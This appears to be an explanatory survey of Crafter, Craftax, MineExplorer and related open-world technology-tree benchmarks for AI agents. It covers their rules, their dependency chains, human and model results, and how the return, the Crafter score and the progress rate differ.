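# Crafter and other open-world technology-tree benchmarks for AI agents

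## What Crafter is and which games are built like it

Crafter is a small two-dimensional survival game that researchers use to test AI agents. The player starts empty-handed in a world it has never seen and has to stay alive while it gathers wood, builds a worktable, makes a pickaxe, digs for stone and works towards iron and diamonds. Each tool lets the player collect new materials, and the game's technology tree is the graph of which steps must come before others. Researchers judge an agent by how far it gets through that tree. Other games and test suites follow the same plan, several of them inside Minecraft, the commercial game that inspired Crafter.

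In these games, the agent is the system under test, which receives observations of the game and chooses actions. A step is one action and the game's response. An episode is one game, from the start until the player dies or time runs out. After each step the agent receives a reward, a number that is usually zero and is higher when the agent has done something the designers wanted to encourage. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error on these rewards, over a very large number of steps. Language models usually play these games without such training and rely on what they have learned elsewhere.

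### The rules of Crafter

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) sets out Crafter's rules. Every episode takes place in a new world of 64 by 64 cells, so memorising a series of moves is useless. A smooth random pattern determines where grassland, lakes and mountains lie. Forests grow in the grassland, and the mountains contain caves, ore and lava. The agent sees only the area around it, nine cells across and seven down, which is 63 of the world's 4,096 cells. Icons below this view show the player's condition and possessions. The agent receives the view and the icons as a single colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, so it must learn to read even the number of stones it is carrying from the picture.

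At each step the agent picks one of 17 actions. Four move it, one does nothing, one puts it to sleep, and one, called "do", acts on whatever is in front of it, for example by chopping a tree, drinking from a lake or hitting a zombie. Four more place a stone, a table, a furnace or a sapling. The remaining six make a pickaxe or a sword out of wood, stone or iron. Most actions have prerequisites. A wood pickaxe requires wood and a nearby table, while an iron one requires wood, coal and iron, with both a table and a furnace nearby. An action without its prerequisites has no effect but still uses up the step.

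The player has levels of health, food, water and rest, and the last three fall over time. Lakes restore water, cows and ripe plants restore food, and sleep restores rest. Once any of the three reaches zero, health starts to drain, and it recovers only while the player is not hungry, thirsty or tired. Zombies roam the grassland, skeletons shoot arrows in the caves, and touching lava is fatal. At night the player's view shrinks and becomes noisy and more zombies appear, so a cave is valuable as shelter from the danger in the open. The episode ends when health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps.

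Crafter records 22 achievements. Seven are for collecting something (wood, stone, coal, iron, a diamond, a sapling, a drink of water), six for making tools and four for placing objects. The other five are killing a zombie, killing a skeleton, eating a cow, eating a plant the player has grown and waking up after a sleep. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode. It also loses 0.1 for each health point lost and gains 0.1 for each one recovered. Since the player never has more than nine health points, rounding the return up to the next whole number gives the number of achievements unlocked in that episode. Some achievements, such as drinking, don't depend on any others, while collecting a diamond requires several others first because only an iron pickaxe can mine it. To compare agents, Hafner combines each agent's success rates on all 22 achievements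 into one Crafter score, which gives extra weight to the rare ones.

Hafner designed these rules to test particular abilities. The player sees only a small part of the map at a time, so memory helps it find its way back to water and avoid searching the same hillside twice for iron. A sapling takes many hundreds of steps to ripen, which makes it hard for a learning algorithm to connect eating the plant with planting it. Hunger and thirst prevent an agent from surviving by doing nothing, as it could in many earlier test games. However, the achievements don't measure these abilities separately. Hafner considered grouping the achievements under headings such as memory and exploration, but decided against it because any grouping would be subjective. If an agent never collects a diamond, its record doesn't show whether it forgot where it had already looked, died of thirst, or never discovered what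 a furnace is for.

### Minecraft, and the case for something smaller

Minecraft's own progression is longer. A player collects wood from trees, makes a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, and uses the pickaxe to mine stone. The player then makes a stone pickaxe to mine iron ore, smelts the ore in a furnace, and makes an iron pickaxe, which can mine diamonds. To finish the game, the player builds and lights a portal to a second world, the Nether, gathers ingredients there that help activate another portal, and goes through it to a third world, the End, to kill the Ender Dragon. Researchers connect programs to the game through platforms such as Project Malmo, which Microsoft, Minecraft's owner, introduced in 2016. MineRL followed in 2019 with recordings of people playing, which contain more than 60 million pairs of game state and action according to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent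 Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025). MineDojo (2022) added tasks described in ordinary language, along with gameplay videos, wiki pages and community posts from the internet. According to *MineEvolve* (2026), researchers have also trained reusable models on such material, including VPT, which learned to operate a keyboard and mouse from video, and STEVE-1, which extended VPT to follow short instructions.

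Although Malmo and MineRL already existed in 2021, Hafner found Minecraft poorly suited to quick research. It ran slowly, required Java and a window server, had no clear way to score an agent, and was too complex for the methods of the day. The last objection no longer holds, since *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports that a team of language-model agents has finished the game.

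The complaint about speed has held up better. *CrafterDojo* (Park, Cho and Ahn, 2025) still describes Minecraft's simulation as slow, resource-intensive and prone to crashing. It adds that when an agent fails in a three-dimensional world with a free camera, it is hard to tell whether the agent misread the scene, steered badly, got lost or had a bad plan. Obtaining a diamond takes a median of 23,975 steps in Minecraft and 712 in a fast version of Crafter. The paper converts these to roughly eleven minutes of computing for Minecraft and eight seconds for Crafter.

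Before Crafter, researchers usually tested many abilities by training agents on many narrow games, such as the roughly 54 in the standard Atari collection. Hafner estimated that the recommended Atari protocol, five training runs per game at 200 million steps each, would take more than 2,000 days on one graphics processor (GPU). Atari games are also nearly deterministic, so an agent can make a lot of progress by memorising. ProcGen, a set of 16 games, fixed this with randomly generated levels but still required separate training on each game. NetHack, a complex text-based dungeon game, offered variety in a single world but required a billion training steps and extensive knowledge of particular items. A Crafter training run of one million steps took less than a day on one GPU. Hafner's aim was "not to replace Minecraft but progress faster towards it".

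### Craftax-Classic and Craftax

*Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduced Craftax-Classic, a faster version of Crafter rewritten in JAX, a programming library that compiles Python code to run on a GPU. Thousands of copies of the world run at once on the same chip that trains the agent. The original Crafter reached at most 1,580 steps per second, counted over the whole training process, and MineRL reached 133. Craftax-Classic reaches about 405,000, which is 257 times the speed of the original.

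Craftax-Classic copies Crafter closely but not exactly. JAX needs the size of every array in advance, so Craftax-Classic allows at most three zombies, three cows and two skeletons at a time, and tracks at most ten growing plants. Matthews and colleagues note that Crafter itself rarely shows more creatures than that at once. A more important difference is that Craftax-Classic offers a "symbolic" observation, a list of 1,345 numbers, as well as the picture. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) itemises the list: 21 numbers for each of the 63 visible cells, giving the type of ground and any creature on it, and 22 more for the player's inventory, condition and surroundings. The symbolic version runs about ten times faster than the picture version, and the agent doesn't have to learn to interpret images, so two results on Craftax-Classic can come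 from agents that faced rather different problems.

Matthews and colleagues expected Craftax-Classic to be solved quickly, so they built a larger game, Craftax, on top of it, with ideas from NetHack. Its world has nine floors joined by ladders. The top floor is essentially Crafter's landscape. Below it are a dungeon, gnomish mines, sewers, vaults, troll mines, a realm of fire, a realm of ice and, at the bottom, a graveyard where the player fights waves of every enemy in the game. Craftax has 19 kinds of creature, compared with Crafter's three, and some must be fought in particular ways. Fire elementals, for instance, require magic or a suitably enchanted sword. The player can make armour, shoot a bow and learn spells from books, and gains a point to spend on strength, dexterity or intelligence on reaching a new floor. Potions come in six colours whose effects are shuffled every episode, so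 the agent has to drink each one to learn what it does and then remember. The agent's view grows to eleven cells by nine, and the time limit to 100,000 steps.

Crafter has 17 actions and Craftax has 43. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) gives 53 for Craftax, but the list in the Craftax paper has 43 entries, and EnvPool's *Craftax*, the documentation for a later C++ version, also gives 43.

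Craftax gives more points for more advanced achievements. In early trials every achievement earned 1 point, as in Crafter, and the agents learned to stay out of the dungeon, where they usually died soon after arriving. Matthews and colleagues therefore sorted the achievements into four classes: 25 basic ones worth 1 point each, 18 intermediate ones worth 3, 15 advanced ones worth 5 and 9 very advanced ones worth 8. The maximum is 226 points, which matches the 67 achievements in their full list but not the 65 mentioned in their text. One of the designers, who knew the rules in detail and could pause before every move, needed about five hours to complete all the achievements in a single run.

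### The wider family

Later projects have mostly reused these worlds and changed what the agent has to do in them. *CrafText Benchmark* (Volovikova, Gorbov and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed list of achievements in Craftax with 3,924 written instructions. Some require an ordinary achievement, while others require the agent to build a shape out of blocks, put an object in a certain position relative to a lake, or respect a condition, such as making a sword only after gathering two stones. The instructions cover 476 distinct goals, most of them worded in five or six ways, and a small program checks whether the agent has reached each goal. Some instructions are reserved for testing and present familiar goals in new words or familiar objects in new combinations. Similarly, *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel,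 2026) gives a trained agent 256 goals in Craftax, each with a text description.

CrafterDojo provides data for training Crafter agents. Minecraft has many gameplay videos, tutorials and wiki pages that a model can learn from before it plays, while Crafter has almost none. Park and colleagues used trained expert agents in Craftax-Classic to generate 20,000 recorded games, averaging 7,887 steps each, and about 1.2 million short captioned clips. They used this data to train Crafter counterparts of Minecraft models, including one that imitates play, as VPT does, and one that follows instructions, as STEVE-1 does. CrafterDojo is more a kit for building agents than a new test, and it keeps Crafter's 22 achievements as the measure of performance.

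Al Omari and colleagues put several agents into the Craftax world at once. Among the Minecraft suites, *LiveCraft* (2026) has 79 tasks: eight separate survival stages, 70 maps made by the player community, and one continuous run from an empty inventory to the Ender Dragon within ten hours. *EviCraft* (2026) also divides the progression into stages and gives the agent a set inventory at the start of each. In one stage, the agent receives 24 blaze powder and 24 ender pearls and only has to activate the End portal. This saves hours of play but doesn't test whether the agent could have collected the ingredients itself.

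The table compares these games. The number of item types needed before collecting a diamond comes from Park and colleagues, who found Crafter's chain only slightly shorter than Minecraft's.

| Name | Year | What the agent sees | Length of the tree | Usually tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 2021 | 9 × 7 cells, as an image | 22 achievements; 9 item types before a diamond | Agents trained by reinforcement learning; language models |
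| Craftax-Classic | 2024 | 9 × 7 cells, as an image or numbers | As Crafter | Agents trained by reinforcement learning |
| Craftax | 2024 | 11 × 9 cells, as an image or numbers | 67 achievements over nine floors | Agents trained by reinforcement learning |
| CrafText | 2025 | The Craftax world and a written instruction | 476 goals, from single achievements to long building jobs | Trained agents that also take in text |
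| CrafterDojo | 2025 | 9 × 7 cells, as an image | As Crafter | Models trained on recorded play, with or without a separate planner |
| Craftax-MA and Craftax-Coop | 2025 | Each agent's own surroundings | Nine floors, as in Craftax | Teams of trained agents |
| Minecraft through MineRL or MineDojo | 2019, 2022 | First-person view in three dimensions | 11 item types before a diamond, then the Nether and the End | Agents trained on human play; language models |
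| *LiveCraft* | 2026 | The running game, in three dimensions | Empty hands to the Ender Dragon | Language models that take in images |
| *EviCraft* | 2026 | Minecraft, in three dimensions | Separate stages, including the Nether and End portals | Language models |

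## How a technology tree makes a long chain of dependencies

A technology tree is a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is something the player can obtain or make, and an arrow from one point to another means the player needs the first to get the second. When several arrows lead to the same point, as with the iron pickaxe, the player needs everything those arrows come from. Park and colleagues wrote a small planning program that uses such a graph of Crafter. Given a target item, the program follows the arrows backwards, skips whatever the player already has and lists what is missing.

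### The path to a diamond

The diamond is at the end of Crafter's technology tree. The player chops trees for wood, uses some of it to build a table, and makes a wood pickaxe beside the table. With this pickaxe, the player can mine stone and coal. Wood and stone make a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron. The player then builds a furnace from stone and, with the furnace and a table nearby, makes an iron pickaxe from wood, coal and iron. Only the iron pickaxe can mine diamonds. Ten of the 22 achievements are on this path. The other twelve, which include making swords, drinking, sleeping and fighting, may keep the player alive but don't unlock any step toward the diamond.

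Hafner lists the materials for each action but not the amounts, which appear in two later papers. Tang, Li and colleagues (2024), whose *Mars* is a set of altered versions of Crafter, print what they describe as the original game's settings. Park and colleagues print the recipes they gave to a language model for planning in Craftax-Classic. Both papers give the same recipes for all six tools and require two pieces of wood for a table. A furnace takes four stones according to Tang and colleagues and one according to Park and colleagues. Both figures may be right, because the papers used different versions of the game.

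| Achievement | Depth | Materials used up | Also required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 1 | None | Nothing |
| Place table | 2 | 2 wood | Nothing |
| Make wood pickaxe | 3 | 1 wood | Table nearby |
| Collect stone | 4 | None | Wood pickaxe |
| Collect coal | 4 | None | Wood pickaxe |
| Place furnace | 5 | 1 or 4 stone | Nothing |
| Make stone pickaxe | 5 | 1 wood, 1 stone | Table nearby |
| Collect iron | 6 | None | Stone pickaxe |
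| Make iron pickaxe | 7 | 1 wood, 1 coal, 1 iron | Table and furnace nearby |
| Collect diamond | 8 | None | Iron pickaxe |

The depth of an achievement is the number of achievements on the longest route to it, counting itself. Coal and the furnace are on side branches because the player can get them at any point between collecting the first stone and making the iron pickaxe. Without them, the path from wood to diamond has eight achievements. In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) arrange eight main achievements of Craftax-Classic by depth from 1 to 8. Counting the arrows between achievements instead gives the same tree a depth of seven.

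### What the graph leaves out

The graph has a single point for wood, but an agent needs at least five pieces to reach a diamond: two for the table and one for each of the three pickaxes. It also needs at least two to five stones, depending on how many the furnace requires. Only the first piece of each material earns a reward, so the agent gets no sign of progress as it gathers the rest. Counting the materials is a separate difficulty from ordering the steps. Park and colleagues print one plan, written by a language model, that puts all ten achievements in a workable order but collects too little stone. It gathers seven pieces of wood and only one stone, then calls for a furnace and a stone pickaxe, each of which needs at least one stone.

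Tables and furnaces cause further detours because in Crafter, unlike Minecraft, the player can't pick them up again. If the iron is far from the first table, the player has to carry it back or build a new workshop on the spot, which means arriving with three pieces of wood, enough stone for a furnace, and coal. The language model in the same experiments planned as if it could take the table and furnace along, as in Minecraft, so the agent had to remember where they were and walk back to them.

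The player also has to find the ore, and for the later materials this takes most of the time. The trained expert agent that Park and colleagues used to record games took a median of 9 steps to obtain wood, 32 for stone, 111 for iron and 712 for a diamond. Only the iron pickaxe comes between the iron and the diamond, yet that stretch took about 600 steps, over five times as long as everything before it. The agent had also learned to put avoiding death above almost everything else, so a player that prioritized speed might be faster.

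Hunger, thirst, darkness and monsters can interrupt the work at any point, and a player who doesn't deal with them dies and loses everything. In the recorded games, the expert spent 23% of its steps asleep. When its energy ran low, it built a shelter on water to keep zombies away. Stones used in a shelter aren't available for a furnace.

### Ten steps at 90 per cent

Suppose a player has a 90% chance of getting each of the ten achievements on the path, and success at one doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. The chance of getting all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. At 95% per achievement, it is about 60%. To collect a diamond in nine games out of ten, the player would need to succeed about 99% of the time at each achievement.

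This model is simple, and most failures in the game aren't final. A player who tries to make a pickaxe without enough wood loses one step and can go back for more, so the 90% has to be the chance of unlocking the achievement at some point before death or the time limit. The chances also aren't independent, because a player who reaches the mountains healthy and well supplied has better prospects at every later stage than one who arrives hungry at dusk.

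### Where human players drop out

Hafner recorded 100 games by five human experts, who had read the instructions and practised for several hours. Every game included wood, a table, a wood pickaxe and stone, but only 12 included a diamond, so all the failures came after the first stone. If the players had been equally likely to fail at each of the ten achievements up to the diamond, a 12% success rate would imply about 81% at each. A player needs a stone pickaxe to mine iron and an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond, so dividing each achievement's success rate by the previous one's gives the share of games that continued.

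| Achievement | Games out of 100 | Share of the games that had reached the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Collect stone | 100 | 100% |
| Make stone pickaxe | 78 | 78% |
| Collect iron | 53 | 68% |
| Make iron pickaxe | 26 | 49% |
| Collect diamond | 12 | 46% |

About half of the remaining games failed at each of the last two stages. The final two percentages are too close to rank, because only 26 games reached the iron pickaxe and a few lucky finds would change the result.

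In most games where a player collected iron but never made an iron pickaxe, the player had not placed a furnace, which is on a side branch of the dependency graph. Players collected coal in 86 games but placed a furnace in only 32. At least 21 of the 53 games with iron therefore had no furnace, and these account for at least 21 of the 27 games in which a player had iron but never made the pickaxe. Players seldom got stuck on the final recipe, since 26 of the 32 games with a furnace went on to an iron pickaxe.

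Why they didn't build the furnace is harder to say. They may have been short of stone, far from a table, or killed first. They may also have been busy with something else, since a low rate doesn't always mean that a task is hard. Every player had a table and could chop wood, which is all a wood sword takes, and yet they made one in only 45 games. The rates for the other eleven achievements off the path were:

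- drinking 92%, placing stone 90%, eating a cow 89% and killing a zombie 84%
- making a stone sword 78%, waking up after a sleep 73% and collecting a sapling 67%
- killing a skeleton 31%, planting a sapling 24%, making an iron sword 22% and eating a grown plant 8%

Players unlocked all 22 achievements in five of the 100 games. They ate a plant in fewer games than they collected a diamond, even though the plant's branch of the tree has only three achievements. This is because the player has to protect the plant until it ripens.

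### Knowing the tree in advance

The human players had been told the rules, and a language model may already know them. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 72 multiple-choice questions about Crafter, and it answered 81% correctly. An agent that follows the tree successfully may be recalling the path instead of discovering it.

*Mars* tests for this by changing the rules. In one of its worlds, mining stone might yield diamonds, and making a table might require them. A search program checks that the player can still reach every achievement, since a change could create a deadlock, for example if wood required a wood pickaxe. Tang and colleagues ran GPT-4 with ReAct, a method in which the model writes down its reasoning before it acts. Its average return was 7.7 in ordinary Crafter and 5.0 in a world with altered dependencies. When they added the ordinary rules of Crafter to the model's instructions,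 its return was 7.9 in ordinary Crafter but fell to 1.8 in the altered world. These are averages over nine games with a wide spread, but the drop from 5.0 to 1.8 is large. Skilled human players who got five games to learn the altered worlds reached returns of 16 to 18.

The small gain in ordinary Crafter matters as much as the loss. A lack of recipes evidently wasn't why GPT-4 was failing there, since supplying them helped only a little.

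### MineExplorer and hidden prerequisites

Minecraft raises the same problem on a larger scale, because many of its recipes are conventions that nobody could guess. In *MINEEXPLORER*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the advantage of already knowing these recipes and test chains of dependencies that an agent can work out from general knowledge. They started with 3,382 short Minecraft tasks from an earlier collection. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 compared each task with a reference sheet of the game's rules and rejected those that depended on knowledge specific to Minecraft, leaving 1,497.

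A team of language-model agents then combined the remaining tasks into chains of one to four tasks, called hops. One agent picked compatible tasks from ten random candidates and wrote an instruction that left the prerequisites unstated, such as asking for a block without mentioning the tool that mines it. Walking to a visible object doesn't count as a hidden prerequisite. Other agents built the scene inside Minecraft, looked for remaining game-specific tricks, and checked that the dependencies formed a graph without loops. Human reviewers accepted 813 of the 1,039 resulting tasks. Long chains are difficult to write as well as to play, and the reviewers accepted only 66% of the four-hop tasks, compared with 89% of the one-hop tasks.

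Small programs check the agent's progress through milestones, one for each task in the chain. A milestone can require the agent to have a certain item in its inventory, be close to a target and facing it, or enter a marked area. It can also require a minimum or maximum number of objects in an area. To test these checks, people watched Claude Opus 4.6 play and rated its performance on a five-point scale. Runs that passed every milestone averaged close to 4, and runs that passed none averaged below 3. The ratings agree reasonably well with the checks, though viewers evidently found the agent partly competent in some of the failed runs.

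Ju and colleagues also calculate a difficulty score for each chain. They label every task with the abilities it requires, out of a list of 14: five kinds of perception, such as noticing where things are; three kinds of reasoning; and six kinds of action, such as jumping or crafting. The score is

d = ‖ΦᵀB‖ / √(|V| × |C|)

Here |V| is the number of tasks in the chain and |C| is 14. The table Φ has a 1 wherever a task requires an ability and a 0 elsewhere. The table B has a 1 wherever one task is a prerequisite of another, directly or indirectly, and each task counts as a prerequisite of itself. Multiplying the two gives, for each task, the number of times each ability is required by that task and its prerequisites. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared counts.

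If every task requires the same three abilities, adding tasks raises the score only when some depend on others. A single task scores √3 / √14, or 0.46. Two unconnected tasks also score 0.46, because the larger sum and the larger divisor cancel out. If one depends on the other, the later task has a count of 2 for each ability, the squares add up to 15, and the score rises to 0.73. A chain of four tasks scores 1.27. Agents completed fewer tasks as the score rose, and for most models success fell by around 50% between the easiest and the hardest tasks.

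Ju and colleagues tested 18 models that accept images. Each attempt lasted at most 1,800 steps of a tenth of a second, or three minutes of play, and the model could look back at up to 20 earlier frames. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 77.7% of the one-hop tasks and 23.9% of the tasks with two to four hops. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview followed with 74.2% and 19.5%, while GPT-5.4 completed 40.4% and 7.6%. The table compares Claude Opus 4.6's success rate at each chain length with the rate expected from compounding if every hop succeeded 77.7% of the time.

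| Hops | Tasks | Completed by Claude Opus 4.6 | Prediction from 77.7% per hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260 | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| 2 | 254 | 32.7% | 60% |
| 3 | 145 | 20.7% | 47% |
| 4 | 154 | 12.3% | 36% |

Compounding alone does not explain these results. At four hops the model completed a third as many tasks as the calculation predicts, and the gap was already wide at two hops. However, the comparison is imperfect because the one-hop tasks are not the separate parts of the longer ones. The parts of a four-hop task may be harder, in which case their success rates would be lower than 77.7%.

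The shared three-minute limit is a less likely explanation. Claude's successful attempts at longer tasks took 107 steps on average, and Ju and colleagues report that tasks not solved early usually remained unsolved.

In two-hop tasks, Claude passed 57% of the milestones and completed 33% of the tasks. If the second milestone is always impossible without the first, Claude passed the first in about 81% of the tasks and the second in only 40% of those. It would then have handled the unstated prerequisite about as reliably as a one-hop task, and most of its failures would have come afterwards. Human reviewers sorted its failed milestones by cause and found that navigation was the most common, ahead of gathering resources. Mistaking the goal accounted for only about 10% of the failures. Models also scored lower on milestones that required reasoning than on those that required perception, so they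 had some trouble with planning too.

Claude Opus 4.6 helped make the test it also took. It filtered and wrote the tasks, and the reviewers judged each task by watching Claude attempt it. The milestone programs and human screening limit the resulting bias, but Claude's lead over other models is less certain than the drop in performance from one hop to four, which appears across the models.

### Long tasks against matched short ones

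*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with no experiments, proposes a stricter comparison to separate the effect of a task's length from the difficulty of its parts. Researchers would divide a long task into stages and start the same agent at the beginning of each stage, with the earlier ones already complete. Multiplying the success rates of the stages gives a predicted success rate for the whole task. The "horizon residual" is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the predicted rate to the observed rate. A residual of zero means that the long task is as hard as its parts suggest, and a positive one means that it is harder.

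In their example, an agent makes four independent repairs to a program and succeeds at each 80% of the time, so its predicted chance of completing all four is 41%. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, the residual is about 1.4. This means that something went wrong beyond ordinary compounding. The agent may have lost track of the goal, been distracted by the long record of its past actions, or made an error that spoiled later work. Finding out which requires a further experiment, such as clearing the record halfway through.

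Peng and colleagues also distinguish the number of stages in a task from its depth, the length of its longest chain. Collecting a diamond in Crafter has ten stages and a depth of eight. Unlocking all 22 achievements has more than twice as many stages but the same depth.

The evidence they cite comes from programming. In ChainSWE, a set of 100 sequences of related bugs, agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the earlier code was correct and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Of 663 later failures, 318 were on bugs that the same systems could fix when they started from correct code. In SWE-Milestone, agents scored about 80% or higher on separate development tasks, but at most 38% when they worked continuously on the same code. Neither study multiplies its success rates on short stages to predict success on the whole sequence, so neither gives a residual. Both show that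 an agent's own earlier work can make the next stage harder, and a Crafter player who used up the nearby trees or settled far from water would be in a similar position.

The closest comparison in Crafter comes from Park and colleagues, who paired their planning program with a trained agent that carries out one instruction at a time. When it had the ingredients and was allowed ten steps, the agent placed a table 83% of the time, placed a furnace 100%, made a wood pickaxe 98% and made a stone pickaxe 79%. Multiplied together, these rates give 64%. Starting from nothing, with the program supplying the correct order, the agent obtained an iron pickaxe in 44% of games. The full task also includes five achievements without a separate success rate: collecting wood, stone, coal and iron, and making the iron pickaxe. A 93% success rate at each of these would explain the difference, so the results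 don't require an extra penalty for the length of the chain.

The agent obtained a diamond in only 7% of games, about a sixth as often as it made an iron pickaxe. Its success rate fell by a larger factor at this last step than over the nine earlier achievements combined. Without earlier training on recorded play, an agent with the same planning program made an iron pickaxe in 1% of games and never collected a diamond.

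## How progress is turned into a score

Researchers summarize a Crafter agent's games in a single number, which can be the return, the Crafter score or the progress rate. All three count the same 22 achievements and usually appear as percentages, so they are easy to confuse.

### The reward and the return

While it plays, the agent receives only the reward, which is 1 point for each new achievement, plus 0.1 for each health point regained and minus 0.1 for each one lost. Over a whole game, the health rewards add up to one tenth of the change in the player's health from start to finish. A player who starts with nine health points and dies therefore loses 0.9 in total, regardless of how much health it lost and regained along the way. A game with 11 achievements that ends in death has a return of 10.1. Hafner added no separate penalty for dying because losing health already reduces the reward.

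The maximum return is 22, so researchers often divide the average return by 22. Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, describe the result as the plain average of the 22 success rates, ignoring the health part of the return. An achievement's success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent unlocks it at least once. Every achievement has the same weight, so an extra percentage point on drinking water counts as much as one on collecting diamonds.

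### The Crafter score

The Crafter score uses the same success rates but averages their logarithms:

S = exp((1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)) − 1

Here sᵢ is the success rate of achievement i in percent, from 0 to 100. The calculation adds 1 to each rate, takes the natural logarithm, averages the 22 results, exponentiates the average and subtracts 1. This is a geometric mean (the 22nd root of the product of 22 numbers) shifted by 1. Without the shift, a single achievement at 0% would make the score zero.

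On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios count equally. Raising the success rate for the diamond from 0% to 1% doubles 1 + s from 1 to 2, and raising another achievement from 49% to 99% doubles it from 50 to 100. Either improvement adds about 1.6 points to a score of 50 and about a third of a point to a score of 10. Hafner intended this effect, and gives the example that starting to find a diamond in 1% of games is a real advance, while collecting wood in 95% of games instead of 90% is not. The formula gives the diamond about 13 times as much credit as the wood.

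Suppose one agent always unlocks the same 11 achievements and never the other 11, while another unlocks each of the 22 in half of its games. Both average 11 achievements per game, but the first agent's score is √101 − 1, or about 9%, and the second agent's is 50%. The second agent scores higher because it can unlock every achievement, though not reliably.

The score can strongly favor breadth. An agent that unlocks each achievement in only 9% of its games averages just two achievements per game, yet it scores 9%, matching the agent with 11 guaranteed achievements. An achievement earns half of its possible credit once its success rate reaches 9%. Someone who needs an agent to do a few things dependably would learn more from the individual success rates than from the score.

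The advantage of this design is that nobody has to decide in advance which achievements are hard, because the weights depend on how often the agent succeeds. Craftax instead uses points set by hand.

The success rates must be in percent, because with fractions between 0 and 1 the agent with 11 guaranteed achievements would score 41% instead of 9%. Success must also be averaged over games before taking the logarithm. *ENGRAM* (2026), which tests language models on Crafter, warns that computing a score for each world and then averaging gives a different quantity. For example, if the agent with 50% success rates unlocks a different half of the achievements in every game, each game scores 9% and so does the average, but the correct score is 50%.

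### Training on the reward, ranking by the score

Hafner points out that agents trained on the reward optimize the score only indirectly, and that this can change their ranking. Raising an achievement's success rate from 49% to 99% adds 0.5 to the average return, while raising the success rate for collecting diamonds from 0% to 1% adds 0.01, yet both gains count equally toward the score. An agent with limited capacity may therefore earn the most reward by perfecting the easy achievements and ignoring the hard ones, which raises its score only slowly.

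Return and score ranked even the first agents differently. Of two standard reinforcement learning methods that Hafner tested, Rainbow had the higher return, 5.0 against 4.2 for PPO, while PPO had the higher score, 4.6% against 4.3%. These gaps are small, but the scoreboard in Crafter's documentation on PyPI, the Python package index, has a larger one. SPRING, an agent built on a language model that is given the Crafter paper, has a score of 27.3% and a return of 12.3. Achievement Distillation, a trained agent, has nearly the same return, 12.6, but a score of only 21.8%.

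Dedieu and colleagues found a similar difference between return and score when they rebuilt an earlier agent. Its return was 47.4% of the maximum, almost the same as the published 46.9%, but its score was 10.7%, compared with the published 15.6%. The rebuilt agent played Craftax-Classic, which differs slightly from the original Crafter, and a few rare achievements are enough to produce such a gap in score. Hafner recommends using the score for final results, while Dedieu and colleagues report both.

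### A budget of one million steps

Hafner allows each agent one million steps of play. More steps would make higher scores easier to reach, but Hafner argues that the benchmark would then compare computing resources instead of the quality of the algorithms.

The success rates cover every episode the agent plays during training, including the earliest ones, and there is no separate evaluation at the end. An agent that learns quickly therefore gets a higher score than one that reaches the same final skill later. Suppose an agent dies after 200 steps in each game during the first half of its budget and survives for 1,000 steps in each game during the second half. It plays 2,500 short games and then 500 long ones. If it unlocks an achievement in all of the long games and none of the short ones, its success rate for that achievement is 17%, even though it succeeds in every game in the second half.

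Counting every episode also helps agents that learn without Crafter's reward, for instance by seeking out new situations. They may do something a few times and then stop, and a test at the end of training would miss what they did.

The return usually covers a different period of training from the score. Hafner averages it over the last 100,000 steps. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models*, use the last 50,000 and report the return in the same row as a score that covers all one million steps. The return therefore measures how the agent performs at the end of training, while the score also includes its earlier performance.

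Some researchers train agents for longer than Hafner's budget of one million steps, so their results don't show how fast an agent learns. Burchi and Timofte (2025), in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, trained their agent for ten million steps and measured its success rates over 256 games. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes an agent trained for ten billion steps, 10,000 times Hafner's budget, that collected a diamond in 35.0% of games, nearly three times the human rate.

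### Return, score and progress rate compared

Language models usually play without any training in the game, so there is no learning period to count. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a suite of six games for testing language models, scores every game from 0 to 100. For Crafter, the score is the percentage of the 22 achievements that the model unlocks in an episode, averaged over episodes. *AUTOMEM* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure and calls it the progression rate. As a fraction, this rate is almost the same as the return divided by 22, because both are plain averages and differ only by the small health part of the return.

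Hafner's 100 recorded human games show how much the measures differ. The progress rate below is calculated from the human success rates, which add up to 13.9 achievements per game. Hafner reports a higher return, 14.3, even though the health part of the return can only bring it below the achievement count. The difference is small next to the spread of 2.3.

| Measure | How the 22 achievements are combined | Games usually counted | Human figure |
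|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter score | Geometric mean of the success rates, shifted by 1 | All training episodes within one million steps | 50.5% |
| Return as a share of the maximum | Plain average, with a small deduction for lost health | Episodes near the end of training | 65% |
| Progress rate | Plain average | About ten games, without training | 63% |

For the same games, human players therefore have a score of 50.5% and a progress rate of 65%. Wu and colleagues list a progress rate of 57.3% for Gemini-3-Pro, which looks superhuman beside the human score but is below the human progress rate. The relative gap between the measures is larger for an agent that presses buttons at random. Its score is 1.6%, but its return of 2.1 is almost 10% of the maximum, largely because it nearly always falls asleep and wakes up again.

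Whether an agent plays at human level also depends on the measure. Dedieu and colleagues reported the first agent to pass the human return within one million steps, at 67.4% against 65.0%, but noted that its score of 27.9% was still far below the human score of 50.5%. Kim and colleagues have since reached a return of 72.5%, with a score of 35.6% that is still below the human one.

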